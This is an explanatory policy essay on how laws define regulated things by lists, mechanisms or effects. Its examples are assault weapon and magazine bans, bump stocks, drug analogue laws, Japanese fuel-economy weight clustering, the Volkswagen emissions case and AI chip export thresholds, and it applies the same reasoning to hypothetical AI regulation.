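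The features were a reasonable guide to which guns turned up in crime. If assault weapons were about 0.5% of civilian guns and about 2% of guns used in crime, an assault weapon was roughly four times as likely as the average gun to be used in crime. The counts are rough, and the underlying studies defined assault weapons differently, but a link that strong would help a detective decide which sales to investigate. Removing the features would not necessarily prevent crimes, though. The people who bought TEC-9s for crime presumably wanted a cheap pistol that held 32 rounds, and the AB-10 also fit that description. A marker can therefore predict harm well and still be a poor thing to ban, because the ban changes the product without changing why people buy it.

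### What happened to gun crime

The ban applied in every state at once, so researchers had no unaffected state for comparison. Koper and colleagues instead compared the years before and after it. They examined the steps by which a ban might work, starting with the prices and production of the banned guns and magazines, then how often police found them in connection with crimes, and finally how many shots attackers fired and how many people they hit.

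For the middle step they used assault weapons' share of crime guns rather than the number of assault weapons. Gun crime of all kinds had fallen steeply since the early 1990s, so the number would probably have dropped even if the law had done nothing. The results for the two markers were very different:

| | Assault weapons | Large magazines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gun crime before the ban | About 2% in most studies, 8% at most | 14–26% |
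| Change after the ban | Share fell by 17–72% across six cities | Use of other guns with large magazines was steady or rose in four cities, at least through the late 1990s |

Even a 72% fall is small in absolute terms, because assault weapons were a small share of gun crime to begin with. If they started at 2%, a 17% drop would leave them at about 1.7% and a 72% drop at about 0.6%. The wide range also reflects differences in the data. For the years before the ban, Milwaukee's figures cover only guns from murder investigations, while Baltimore's and Boston's cover every gun that police recovered. The decline in Baltimore also cannot be attributed entirely to the federal law, because Maryland passed its own assault weapons law a few months earlier.

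Most of the decline came from assault pistols such as the TEC-9, which police had reported about three times as often as assault rifles before the ban. The researchers found no clear decline in assault rifles, though crimes with them were rare and the legal near-copies made the trend harder to interpret.

More importantly, criminals kept using other guns with large magazines, which offset the decline in assault weapons. Someone who couldn't get a TEC-9 with 32 rounds could substitute a standard pistol and an exempt magazine that held 15 or 20. Koper and colleagues attributed the failure to reduce the use of large magazines mainly to the huge exempt stock, which recent imports had enlarged.

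"An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban" (2004) concluded that none of the recent fall in gun violence could be clearly credited to the ban. It also said a final verdict would be premature, because the law exempted millions of existing guns and magazines, which guaranteed that any effect would come slowly. If Congress renewed the ban, the report expected its effect on gun violence to be "small at best" and perhaps too small to measure reliably. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004.

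### How to bound a rule's effect

Congress could have anticipated some of this. Several studies of how often criminals used assault weapons predate the law, and a rough multiplication shows how much a ban could achieve:

reduction in harm = share of the harm that involves the regulated product × fall in its use × share of harm avoided when someone switches to a substitute

The last factor is the one people tend to forget. It would be 100% if everyone who lost access to an assault weapon gave up on the crime, and 0% if the replacement gun did just as much damage. Nobody has measured it well. Suppose it is 20%, so that an attacker who has to use a different gun does a fifth less harm, and suppose the ban halves the use of the product:

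| | Share of harm | Fall in use | Harm avoided per switch | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Large magazines | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

These values are illustrative, but the first column comes from the evidence. If the other two factors are equal, a magazine ban could do ten times as much as an assault weapons ban, because criminals used large magazines ten times as often as assault weapons.

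An upper bound uses the highest plausible value for each factor. If assault weapons accounted for 8% of gun crime, their use fell by 72%, and substitutes caused no harm, the ban would prevent 5.8% of the harm from gun crime. No real ban would come near this, because it assumes that criminals without an assault weapon would go unarmed. With the more usual 2% share, the upper bound is about 1.4%. The method equates a product's share of crimes with its share of the harm, so it understates the effect if attacks with that product injure more people than average. The few available studies suggest that attacks with semiautomatics, including those with large magazines, involve more shots and more wounds.

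A study of handgun attacks in one city provides a check on the 2% estimate for magazines. Attackers fired more than ten shots in 3% of incidents, which produced almost 5% of the gunshot victims. A ten-round limit can hardly affect attacks with ten or fewer shots, so it could have spared at most that 5%, or about 2.5% if it halved the use of large magazines. To reach 2% with use halved, the limit would have had to spare four-fifths of the people shot in the longer attacks it affected, even though those attackers would still have had ten rounds each. The illustrative 20% is therefore probably too generous for ordinary handgun crime, at least if other cities resemble this one, and a magazine ban's effect might be nearer 1% than 2%.

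More than 10,000 people died in gun murders in the United States in 2000, so a 0.2% reduction would save about 20 lives a year and a 2% reduction about 200. The number of murders varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so an evaluation might find no effect even if the law worked. A legislature might well accept a rule that imposes little burden and saves 200 lives a year, even if no study can detect the effect, but it should know in advance that it is unlikely to get more than that.

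The same calculation works for an AI rule. Suppose a law requires safeguards against fraud on all models above a compute threshold. If criminals use those models in 30% of online fraud, the safeguards halve that use, and criminals who switch to smaller models steal 10% less, then the law reduces online fraud by 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but writing down all three is useful because a drafter who considers only the 30% will expect far too much. For help with making a biological weapon, the 10% could instead be close to 100% as long as no uncovered model gives useful help, but it would fall quickly once one did. Models released for download are AI's equivalent of the exempt magazines, because people keep their copies and a later law cannot easily take them back.

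### Supporters' reply

Supporters of the ban have two main responses to the disappointing evaluation. They argue that Congress weakened the law with exemptions and then let it expire before it could work. They also argue that the ban should be judged by whether it reduces mass shootings, not by its effect on ordinary gun crime.

The argument about exemptions is convincing for magazines. The ban lasted ten years, began with at least 25 million exempt magazines and let in nearly 5 million more, so its results can't show what a ten-round limit does once large magazines become scarce. Koper and colleagues made the same point, and thought further limits on imports might be necessary for the ban to work as intended. In the multiplication, the fall in use was zero, and a longer or stricter law might have made that fall larger.

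The argument that the ban needed more time is less convincing for the guns. More time would have reduced the exempt stock of TEC-9s and AR-15s, but manufacturers could have kept selling near-copies for as long as the law lasted. Those near-copies would have become less dangerous only as the old magazines wore out, which would have been an effect of the magazine limit. A better answer is that Congress could have written a stricter test for the guns, as several states later did.

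The argument about mass shootings is stronger, because it changes the first factor. Koper and colleagues report that attackers used assault weapons or other semiautomatics with large magazines in 6 of 15 mass shootings between 1984 and 1993 that left at least six people dead or at least twelve wounded. That is 40%, compared with 14–26% for large magazines in gun crime generally. One of these attacks, in January 1989, did much to start the campaign for a ban. A man with a civilian version of the AK-47 killed 5 children and wounded 29 people at a school in Stockton, California.

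More recent figures for the guns alone show the same contrast. *Supreme Court asks* (Bragg, 2026) cites research finding that about 30% of fatal public mass shootings from 1966 to 2023 involved an assault weapon. Rifles of every kind accounted for 3% of gun murders and similar killings in 2024, and handguns for 53%. In most of the remaining cases, police did not state the type of gun, so the true share for rifles is probably somewhat higher.

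With a 30% share and the same illustrative values as before, an assault weapons ban would reduce deaths in mass shootings by 3%, fifteen times its estimated effect on gun crime overall. Each switch to another weapon may also avoid more harm. A robber who shoots one person rarely needs more than ten rounds, but someone trying to kill as many people as possible does, and each pause to reload gives people a chance to run or tackle him. If each switch avoided 50% of the harm rather than 20%, deaths would fall by 7.5%. But someone who plans a massacre for months can find a banned weapon or a good substitute more easily than most criminals, so the fall in use might be smaller.

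The law's supporters and critics often judge it by different harms. Koper and colleagues had to infer its target, writing that the ban was "arguably" meant to reduce the number of gunshot victims. Mass shootings cause a very small share of gun deaths, so preventing a tenth of these shootings would barely change the national murder rate. Whether that counts as success depends on what Congress was trying to do, which it could have stated in the law.

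### Later studies of mass shootings

Later researchers have mostly taken up the supporters' question. *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019) examined 69 attacks that each killed at least six people. At least 44 of them (64%) involved a large magazine, and those attacks killed 62% more people on average than the others. States without a ban on large magazines had more than twice the rate of high-fatality attacks and more than three times as many deaths from them a year. The researchers concluded that the bans appear to reduce both.

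The comparison between states may not isolate the effect of banning large magazines, because states with bans tend to have other gun laws too and differ from the rest in many ways that a statistical model may not capture. The 62% also partly reflects the attackers' intentions, since someone who means to kill many people is more likely to bring a large magazine. Without one, that person might still kill more people than other attackers do. Neither problem affects the finding that nearly two-thirds of the attacks involved large magazines, which gives the magazine limit a much larger first factor for mass shootings than for ordinary gun crime.

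Lundberg and colleagues (2024) studied the federal ban itself in *Public Mass Shootings: Counterfactual Trend Analysis of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, published in a JMIR journal. They estimated how many public mass shootings would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. By their estimate, the ban prevented up to 5 while it was in force, and keeping it would have prevented up to 38 more through 2022. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on projecting a trend almost two decades past the end of the law. The first is uncertain too, because it is based on a handful of events and other things besides the ban changed in 1994. The study also cannot show which marker mattered, because the restrictions on guns and magazines began and ended on the same days.

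RAND, a research institute that reviews studies of gun laws, rates bans on assault weapons and bans on large magazines separately. In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, it found limited evidence that large-magazine bans reduce mass shootings and inconclusive evidence on whether assault weapon bans do. A "limited" rating requires at least one study without serious flaws that found a significant effect, though other studies may be inconclusive. An "inconclusive" rating means that the studies don't establish whether a ban works.

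The ratings are still consistent with the multiplication and the 2004 evaluation. The magazine limit covered more of the harm than the features test did, and it restricted something a shooter uses to cause that harm. Manufacturers could satisfy the features test with small changes to their guns. If a legislature could pass only one of the two, the evidence favours the magazine limit, though it isn't strong enough to be certain that the limit works.

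### The Supreme Court argument of December 2026

US courts may soon decide how much freedom legislatures have to choose such markers. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard two challenges together, *Khaya v. Cook County* and *Grant v. Higgins*. The first concerns a 1993 ordinance in Cook County, Illinois, that identifies banned guns partly by model and partly by design features (Gooding, 2026, *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*). The second concerns a Connecticut ban, also from 1993, which the state expanded after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School and again in 2023. Federal appeals courts had sided with the governments in both cases.

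The two sides offered the justices different tests. Peter Patterson, for the gun owners, argued that the Second Amendment protects any weapon in common use for lawful purposes, and that millions of Americans own AR-15s. Elizabeth Prelogar, for Connecticut and Cook County, wanted legislatures to be able to ban "unusually dangerous" weapons. According to Reason's *SCOTUS seems inclined to overturn AR-15 bans* (2026), she would judge this by "technical capabilities" that make a weapon an outlier among arms.

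Prelogar told the justices that the rifles have a greater range and "wounding capacity" than semiautomatic handguns, Bragg reports. That argument supports a capability-based marker, so it does not fit well with a statute that partly lists design features. A rifle's range and the wounds it causes depend mainly on its ammunition and barrel. Many hunting rifles match or exceed the AR-15 in range and wounding capacity, and removing a bayonet mount changes neither.

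Several justices questioned the distinction between semiautomatic rifles and handguns. Brett Kavanaugh said that "all guns are dangerous", and Samuel Alito called the comparison between the two types a "hotly disputed empirical issue", according to *AR-15 Bans* (Henderson, 2026), which draws on reports by SCOTUSblog and Forbes. Amy Coney Barrett told Prelogar that her reasons for calling AR-15s dangerous and unusual "would seemingly translate right over to semiautomatic handguns". The Court protected the keeping of handguns at home for self-defence in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

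Barrett's objection is that the marker is under-inclusive. If the target harm is gun murder in general, the law should regulate handguns, which account for far more killings than any rifle, but the Constitution forbids extending the ban to them. The challengers relied heavily on the number of handgun killings to argue that handguns are deadlier. But their figures show total deaths, which depend on how many people own and carry each kind of gun as well as on how much damage it does. An AR-15 could be more dangerous in each attack and still account for a small share of murders. The governments' case depends on harm per attack being the right measure, while the challengers' case depends on using total harm.

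One problem with the common-use test is that a product becomes harder to ban the longer it sells. Chief Justice John Roberts asked Patterson whether Connecticut could have passed a similar law in 1990, before so many people owned the rifles. He also said that "common" must refer to how much people use a weapon. Elena Kagan found it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology for its "super dangerous qualities", and gave the example of grenade launchers. Neil Gorsuch suggested avoiding the problem by asking whether a weapon suits self-defence and militia service. He thought a semiautomatic rifle would meet that test on its first day on sale. His test would remove the advantage of selling quickly, but legislatures would be unable to ban such a rifle however early they acted.

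Barrett was uneasy about that result too. She told Patterson that his position would leave legislatures few options against what he conceded was a social problem. He offered some that don't depend on the type of gun, including "red flag" laws, which let a court take guns from a person it finds dangerous, and restrictions on violent felons and on guns in schools. Those rules use a marker on the person or the place instead of the product. They could apply to a handgun, an AR-15 or a near-copy, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by redesigning the gun. But they depend on someone noticing the dangerous person in time.

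Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted five justices who seemed inclined to reject the bans, while CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* described the Court as closely divided. Both laws stay in force until the decision, which should come by early July 2027. The ruling's breadth may matter as much as who wins. Kris Brown, the president of the gun control group Brady, told Bragg that a narrow ruling could protect AR-15s because they are popular but leave other restrictions in place. A broader ruling could set a standard that magazine limits might also fail, and legislatures would then lose magazine capacity as a marker, which has better evidence behind it.

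## Wording the definition: lists, mechanisms and effects

After choosing a marker, lawmakers have to define it. A definition can list what it covers, by name or by parts. It can also describe how the thing works (its mechanism) or what it does or could do (its effect). Gun and drug laws have used all three approaches, and each has failed in a different way.

### Machine guns and bump stocks

Congress has restricted machine guns since 1934 and defines them by mechanism. A machine gun is a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot, without manual reloading," and "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers parts meant to convert other guns into machine guns. The president of the National Rifle Association (NRA) proposed the trigger wording at a House hearing. The word "function" was usefully broad because some guns of the time fired at the push of a button.

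A bump stock makes a semiautomatic rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun without altering its trigger. It replaces the part that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the rifle can slide. The shooter keeps one finger still on a ledge and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the rifle back from the finger, which lets the trigger reset, and the push then bumps the trigger into the finger again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor later gave these rates of fire:

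| Shooter and weapon | Rounds per minute |
|---|---|
| Ordinary person with an AR-15 | About 60 |
| Professional sport shooter with an AR-15 | Up to 180 |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400–800 |
| Military M16 on automatic | 700–950 |

In October 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In 2018 it reversed that position and gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks and sued.

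In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ATF had exceeded its authority. Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the trigger movement that fires the gun. With a bump stock, the trigger must still reset before every shot, so each function fires only one shot, however quickly the next follows. He also held that the rifle does not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to maintain the right forward pressure. He compared it to a pump-action shotgun that fires repeatedly if the shooter holds down the trigger and works the pump. ATF accepts that this shotgun is not a machine gun.

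Sotomayor, dissenting, took a function of the trigger to mean the shooter's act that starts the firing. She reasoned that with either an M16 or a bump stock, the shooter pulls the trigger once, then keeps pressing backward with the M16 or forward with the bump stock. She cited congressional reports from 1934 that described a machine gun as firing repeatedly with "a single pull of the trigger". She warned that the majority's reading would help people evade the law with other devices. One owner had mounted a motorised fishing reel inside the trigger guard to work the trigger for him.

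Her reading fits the law's purpose better. Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he thought the text left him no choice. The drafters probably never asked whether the phrase described the trigger or the shooter, because the answer was the same for the guns they had in mind. A law that defines a device by its mechanism can miss other devices that produce the same result in a different way.

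Thomas noted that Congress could have used rate of fire instead. That would be a definition by effect, and the statute would have to specify who shoots, how, and for how long. Some people can bump fire an ordinary AR-15 by hooking a finger through a belt loop, though they can't aim well, so a limit on the highest rate anyone can reach might cover most semiautomatic rifles. Even the rate for normal shooting is uncertain. At Sotomayor's 180 rounds a minute, emptying a 30-round magazine takes ten seconds. Lowy, in *Comments on Assault Weapons, the Right to Arms*, relies on a court's figure of about five seconds, or 360 rounds a minute. A limit of 300 rounds a minute would cover the AR-15 under the court's figure but not under Sotomayor's.

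Stretching the old definition may also have delayed legislation. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted bump stocks banned, warned in 2018 that only legislation could ban them and that courts would reject ATF's reasoning. Alito suggested that Congress might already have acted if the agency had kept to its first interpretation.

### State gun laws after 2004

When the federal assault weapons ban expired in 2004, states were left to write their own definitions. *Assault Weapons*, a survey by the gun control group Giffords, counts twelve states with general bans. Eight of them now use a one-feature test, at least for rifles, instead of the federal two-feature test. Colt's Match Target, which stayed legal under federal law by keeping only its pistol grip, would be banned under a one-feature test, but a manufacturer can remove the last feature too.

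In California, manufacturers found ways around both a list of banned models and a one-feature test. The state's 1989 law named about 40 models, and companies responded with near-copies, some differing in little more than the name. In 1999, before the federal ban ended, the legislature added rifles with a detachable magazine and any one listed feature. State regulations then defined a magazine as detachable if it came out without a tool, and counted a bullet as a tool. According to the California Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *SB 880* (2016), manufacturers responded with the "bullet button", a magazine release that the shooter presses with the tip of a bullet. The magazine was no longer legally detachable, although a shooter could still change it in seconds. By 2012 Colt, Smith & Wesson and other large companies were selling "California compliant" rifles with this button.

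The legislature tried again in 2016. It required a rifle with a listed feature to have a fixed magazine, meaning one that nobody could remove without disassembling the action (the moving parts that load and fire the gun). Within days, the trade report *'New' bullet button is compliant with fresh ban on 'old' bullet buttons* (2016) described a replacement device that met the new wording. Such devices release the magazine once the shooter has opened the rifle slightly, which counts as disassembly. This is at least more trouble than pressing a button, so the new definition came closer to restricting the speed of reloading, which is what matters.

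The 2016 bill still left out rifles with none of the listed features. Its supporters argued that the gunman who killed 69 people at a youth camp in Norway in 2011 could kill so many because he could reload quickly. But his rifle, a Ruger Mini-14, had no listed feature and was legal in California. The bill required a fixed magazine only on rifles with a listed feature, so the Mini-14 could keep its detachable one.

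Colorado has used a broader definition, based on how a gun fires. It defines a semiautomatic firearm as one that uses some of the energy from each cartridge to load the next and needs a separate "pull, release, push, or initiation" of the trigger for each shot. A manufacturer cannot design around that and still sell a semiautomatic. The definition includes many guns not associated with massacres, but the law restricts only certain semiautomatics, and it lets people buy many of those after a background check, a sheriff's approval and safety training.

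California's law on convertible pistols, AB 1127, defines them by both a part and a capability. Since July 2026, dealers may not sell a semiautomatic pistol that has a "cruciform trigger bar" and can be readily converted into a machine gun, according to Gun Owners of California's *AB 1127 Overview* (2025). The bar is a cross-shaped part found in Glock pistols. Criminals convert these pistols with a small illegal device called a switch.

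Ten days after the governor signed the law, news came that Glock would replace most of its pistols with a new V Series. The Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols* noted that the company had not said whether the new models would accept switches. *Glock Retools*, in the NRA's magazine America's 1st Freedom, reported that the new law would not ban them, although the state would still have to add them to its roster of approved handguns. The redesign did what the legislature wanted if switches don't work on the new pistols. But if some modified switch does work, the trigger bar was no better a marker than a bayonet mount. The law covers only pistols that have both the bar and the capability, so a convertible pistol without the bar escapes it. Dropping the bar from the definition would close that gap, but dealers would then have to judge how "readily" each pistol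 could be converted.

Most assault weapon laws define the term precisely enough for a gun shop to follow. Their usual weakness is that a manufacturer can use the same definition to design a gun that falls outside it. An essay in The Regulatory Review argues instead that all such laws are futile because "assault weapon" has no fixed meaning. Various statutes and bills have applied the term to paintball guns, most handguns and most rifles. This is a fair complaint about the label, and the inconsistency makes public debate confusing, but a court applies the definition in the statute.

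### Drugs by molecule, by family and by effect

Makers of illegal drugs can redesign their products by changing a few atoms. The main US drug law mostly lists substances one by one. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that an unlisted substance meant for human consumption can still count as a controlled "analogue" if its effect or chemical composition resembles that of a drug in the two strictest categories. The Drug Enforcement Administration has said that this provision may control a drug less effectively than listing it.

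In 2018 the agency temporarily banned a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the ban permanent. It covers any substance whose molecule differs from fentanyl's in one or more of five ways, such as having one ring of atoms swapped for another. The Attorney General may publish a list of the substances covered, but unlisted ones are still illegal. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether the law covers it, even if nobody has ever taken it.

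However, a chemical's structure does not reliably show how dangerous it is. The fentanyl family includes thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do, which appears to be why the DEA could not ban them all permanently by itself. Critics call the definition over-inclusive because some of the chemicals may be inactive, and under-inclusive because it leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Over-inclusion can have serious consequences, since some offences involving these chemicals carry mandatory prison sentences. Several bills would have created a fast way to remove substances from the ban if they turned out to be harmless, but the 2025 act did not include one.

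A 2019 bill instead defined the banned class by the receptor that opioids activate. That would have covered unrelated opioids as well, because it described the mechanism that produces the effect. But someone would have had to test whether each new substance activated the receptor, and the class includes morphine, which hospitals need.

The United Kingdom went furthest towards defining drugs by effect. Shops had been selling "legal highs", drugs whose makers altered the formula each time Parliament banned one. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 banned the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition would otherwise cover tea, so the act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also exempts drugs that the older Misuse of Drugs Act controls by name or chemical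 family. The definition is capability-based because it depends on what a substance can do to the mind, not on whether anyone has come to harm.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Six months after the act took effect, police reported that 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling these drugs. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24, and the Home Office thought the act might be largely responsible. Use among children under 16 did not change significantly. Use in prisons stayed widespread and in some cases rose. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

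Street dealers took over much of the trade, and new substances kept appearing, though the evidence for this came from a few samples. The review suggested that chemists might still have a reason to invent drugs, either because the older act carried heavier penalties or because a new drug could evade the laws of other countries. The campaign group Transform, in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), read these findings as an admission of extensive failure, while the Home Office concluded that most of the main aims appeared to have been achieved. They differ largely over which aim matters most. The act did well at closing shops but much less well at ending the "cat and mouse" game with chemists, and ending that game was the main attraction of defining drugs by effect. The review could not establish how much the act caused, because it applied to the whole country at once and the government later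 moved some of the most widely used drugs to the older act.

### Proving an effect in court

To convict a seller under the 2016 act, British prosecutors must show that the substance can affect the mind. A laboratory first matches the seized sample to a reference sample of a known compound. The prosecution then relies on laboratory tests of that compound, done on cells or chemicals instead of people, and on an expert who explains them. If nobody has tested the compound, the police must commission tests before deciding whether to pursue the case. Selling a new drug for people to take is illegal from the first sale, but a conviction may have to wait for test results.

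Defendants challenged this evidence for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis, and for nitrous oxide (laughing gas), and lost every case. Although people have inhaled laughing gas recreationally for two centuries, the Court of Appeal did not settle that it is psychoactive until 2018.

Prosecutors can reuse the same tests and expert statements when a compound turns up again, so later cases are easier. In practice, the definition by effect gradually produces a list of tested compounds. Its advantage over an ordinary list is that compounds can be added without new legislation from Parliament.

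The three forms compare roughly as follows:

| Form | What the authorities must show | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| List of names or parts | The product is on the list or has the part | The maker changes the name or the part |
| Mechanism | The product works in the way described | Another mechanism gives the same result |
| Effect | The product can produce the result | Nobody has tested it, or experts disagree |

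### One AI clause in three versions

Suppose a legislature is worried about AI models that help people break into computer networks. Its bill forbids a developer to release a "dangerous model" until an independent laboratory has reviewed the safeguards. The drafters could define that term in any of the three forms:

- **List:** a model named in the schedule to this act, or an exact copy of one.
- **Mechanism:** a model that can break into a computer network after a single instruction, without further human input.
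- **Effect:** a model that can give an unskilled person substantial help in breaking into a computer network.

Five imaginary models show where the versions differ:

| Model | List | Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: named in the schedule, and attacks on one instruction | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B: model A after a little extra training | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| C: model A, altered so that the user must press "continue" before each step | Missed | Missed | Covered |
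| D: a new model that writes attack programs for the user to run | Missed | Missed | Covered, if someone can prove it |
| E: a security tool that companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses | Missed | Covered | Covered |

The list is the easiest to apply, but a developer could escape it by changing a few of the model's internal numbers. Adding "or any modified version" would cover B and C, though courts would have to decide how much modification makes a new model. It would not cover D, which nobody had built when the legislature wrote the schedule.

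The mechanism version has nearly the same problem as the machine gun definition. The "continue" button in model C serves the same purpose as a bump stock. The user presses it fifty times, and the model breaks into the network nearly as fast. A developer could correctly say that the model needs further human input. The legislature could then ban models that need only trivial input, but someone would have to decide what counts as trivial.

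The effect version, as worded, covers all five. It could still miss two models that each give modest help and together give a great deal. More often it would fail for lack of proof. Proving "substantial help" requires a comparison, such as between novices who use the model and novices who have only a search engine. Suppose a laboratory randomly puts 20 people in each group, and 7 succeed with the model and 3 without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in seven. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, that would happen only about one time in a thousand. The larger trial gives much better evidence, but it takes longer and costs more, and the developer may have released a new version by the time it ends.

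Covering Model E is a different kind of error. A company that tests its own defences is doing what the legislature would want, but both broad versions of the definition cover its tool because the same ability could serve an attacker. A delay for review may be reasonable, but a prison sentence for releasing the tool would not be.

Britain moved one group of synthetic cannabinoids to its stricter drug law in December 2016, about seven months after its broad ban began. AI rules could similarly combine a broad definition by effect with a list. The definition could trigger light duties, such as testing a model and reporting the results, and a regulator could then add models that did badly to a list that carries heavier duties.

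But having two tiers can also delay stricter control. That same month, the government's drug advisers recommended temporary control under the stricter law for U-47,700, a synthetic opioid. The minister refused because a temporary order carried no penalty for possession, even in prison, where the broad ban made possession an offence. The opioid stayed under this weaker law until permanent control began in June 2017. A two-tier AI law would avoid this problem if every duty in the lower tier also applied in the upper one.

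## Predicting how companies will redesign: cars and AI chips

Once a rule's wording is public, companies can look for the cheapest way to escape it, as the makers of near-copies of banned rifles did, but lawmakers can look for it first. A company whose product is just over a threshold will usually change the product so that the rule no longer applies, if doing so costs less than obeying the rule.

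Suppose a duty that costs $5 million applies to every machine with a score of 100 or more, and each point a maker takes off the score costs it $1 million in lost sales. Makers of machines that score from 100 to 103 would save money by cutting the score to 99, while the maker of a machine that scores 120 would keep its score and carry out the duty. Scores would then cluster at 99, with a gap just above.

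### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan's fuel economy standards produced clusters like this. The government sets a target in kilometres per litre for each class of car, and the target drops in steps as weight increases. A company must meet the targets on average across the cars it sells. Until a revision in 2009, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kg. The maker of a 1,510 kg car that got 10.5 km per litre could therefore reach the target by making the car 24% more economical or by adding 10 kg.

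Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for signs that companies had added the weight. They counted every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year, in weight bands 10 kg wide. To estimate how many cars each band would have held without the steps, they fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps. The band at 1,520 kg held 3.75 times as many cars as estimated, and the band at 2,020 kg held 8.5 times as many. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new ones. This is hard to explain except by the rule, since buyers had no reason to change their preferred weight that year to match the new steps.

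The rule made about 10% of the cars heavier, by 110 kg on average, or about a tenth of their weight. These figures are probably a little low, because the method assumes that no car moved up more than one step.

The extra weight makes cars burn more fuel, which is the opposite of what the standards were for. It also makes them more dangerous to everyone outside them. Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of that danger from earlier research, which found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points over its lifetime. They valued a life at $9.3 million:

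110 kg × 2.2 pounds per kg ÷ 1,000 × 0.0009 × $9.3 million ≈ $2,026 per heavier car

Japan's new-car sales are about 5 million a year. If 10% of those cars are heavier, the cost is about $1 billion a year, including roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetimes of each year's cars. Ito and Sallee call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It leaves out the extra fuel and assumes that the heavier versions sold as well as the others, because the data cover versions, not sales.

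The government had a reason to base targets on weight. A single target would be much harder for large cars to meet, and requiring the same result from every car wastes money when some can improve more cheaply than others. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets did better than a single target that every car had to meet, even after subtracting the harm from the added weight. A single target worked better still if companies that beat it could sell their surplus to companies that missed it. Trading spreads the cost much as weight-based targets do, without rewarding companies for building heavier cars.

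Under a subsidy that began in 2009, buyers received about $1,000 for a car that met the new target for its weight. Most ordinary cars that companies redesigned to qualify became more economical and heavier. But the targets for Japan's smallest cars hardly varied with weight, and most of those that qualified became more economical and slightly lighter. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because buyers of very small cars may care more about fuel, but we would expect this difference if companies add weight only when the rule rewards it.

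The United States avoids steps by lowering its targets smoothly as a car's footprint (the area between its wheels) increases. Companies have no particular size to aim for, but they can get a slightly easier target for nearly every car by making it larger.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Japan's rule depended on weight, which the government wasn't trying to change. The US limits on nitrogen oxides, which are pollutants in car exhaust, came close to measuring the harm directly, because each type of car had to pass a laboratory test of its emissions.

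Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because the company had installed software that recognised the test. According to the notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which closely matched the official test procedure. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company admitted installing the software in nearly half a million US cars, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service.

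Volkswagen's software was illegal, unlike adding weight to a car in Japan. The Clean Air Act bans such software as a "defeat device", but the ban didn't help regulators find it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* traces the discovery to a 2014 analysis by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, which cast doubt on how clean the cars were on the road. Some of the affected models dated from 2009. Regulators needed measurements from ordinary driving, or tests that the software couldn't recognise. A more precise laboratory test wouldn't have helped, because the cars did meet the limit in the laboratory.

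### The October 2022 limits on AI chips

The US government wants to keep China from using American chips to develop AI for military purposes. It usually can't see what a chip in another country is doing, so it restricts exports by the chip's specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits for AI chips that October. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions:

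- a processing score of 4,800 or more
- the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more

For most buyers in China, the bureau would presume that it should refuse the licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

The processing score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the score comes out the same. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, its main AI chip when the bureau was drafting the rule, gives 312 trillion operations at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits:

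312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

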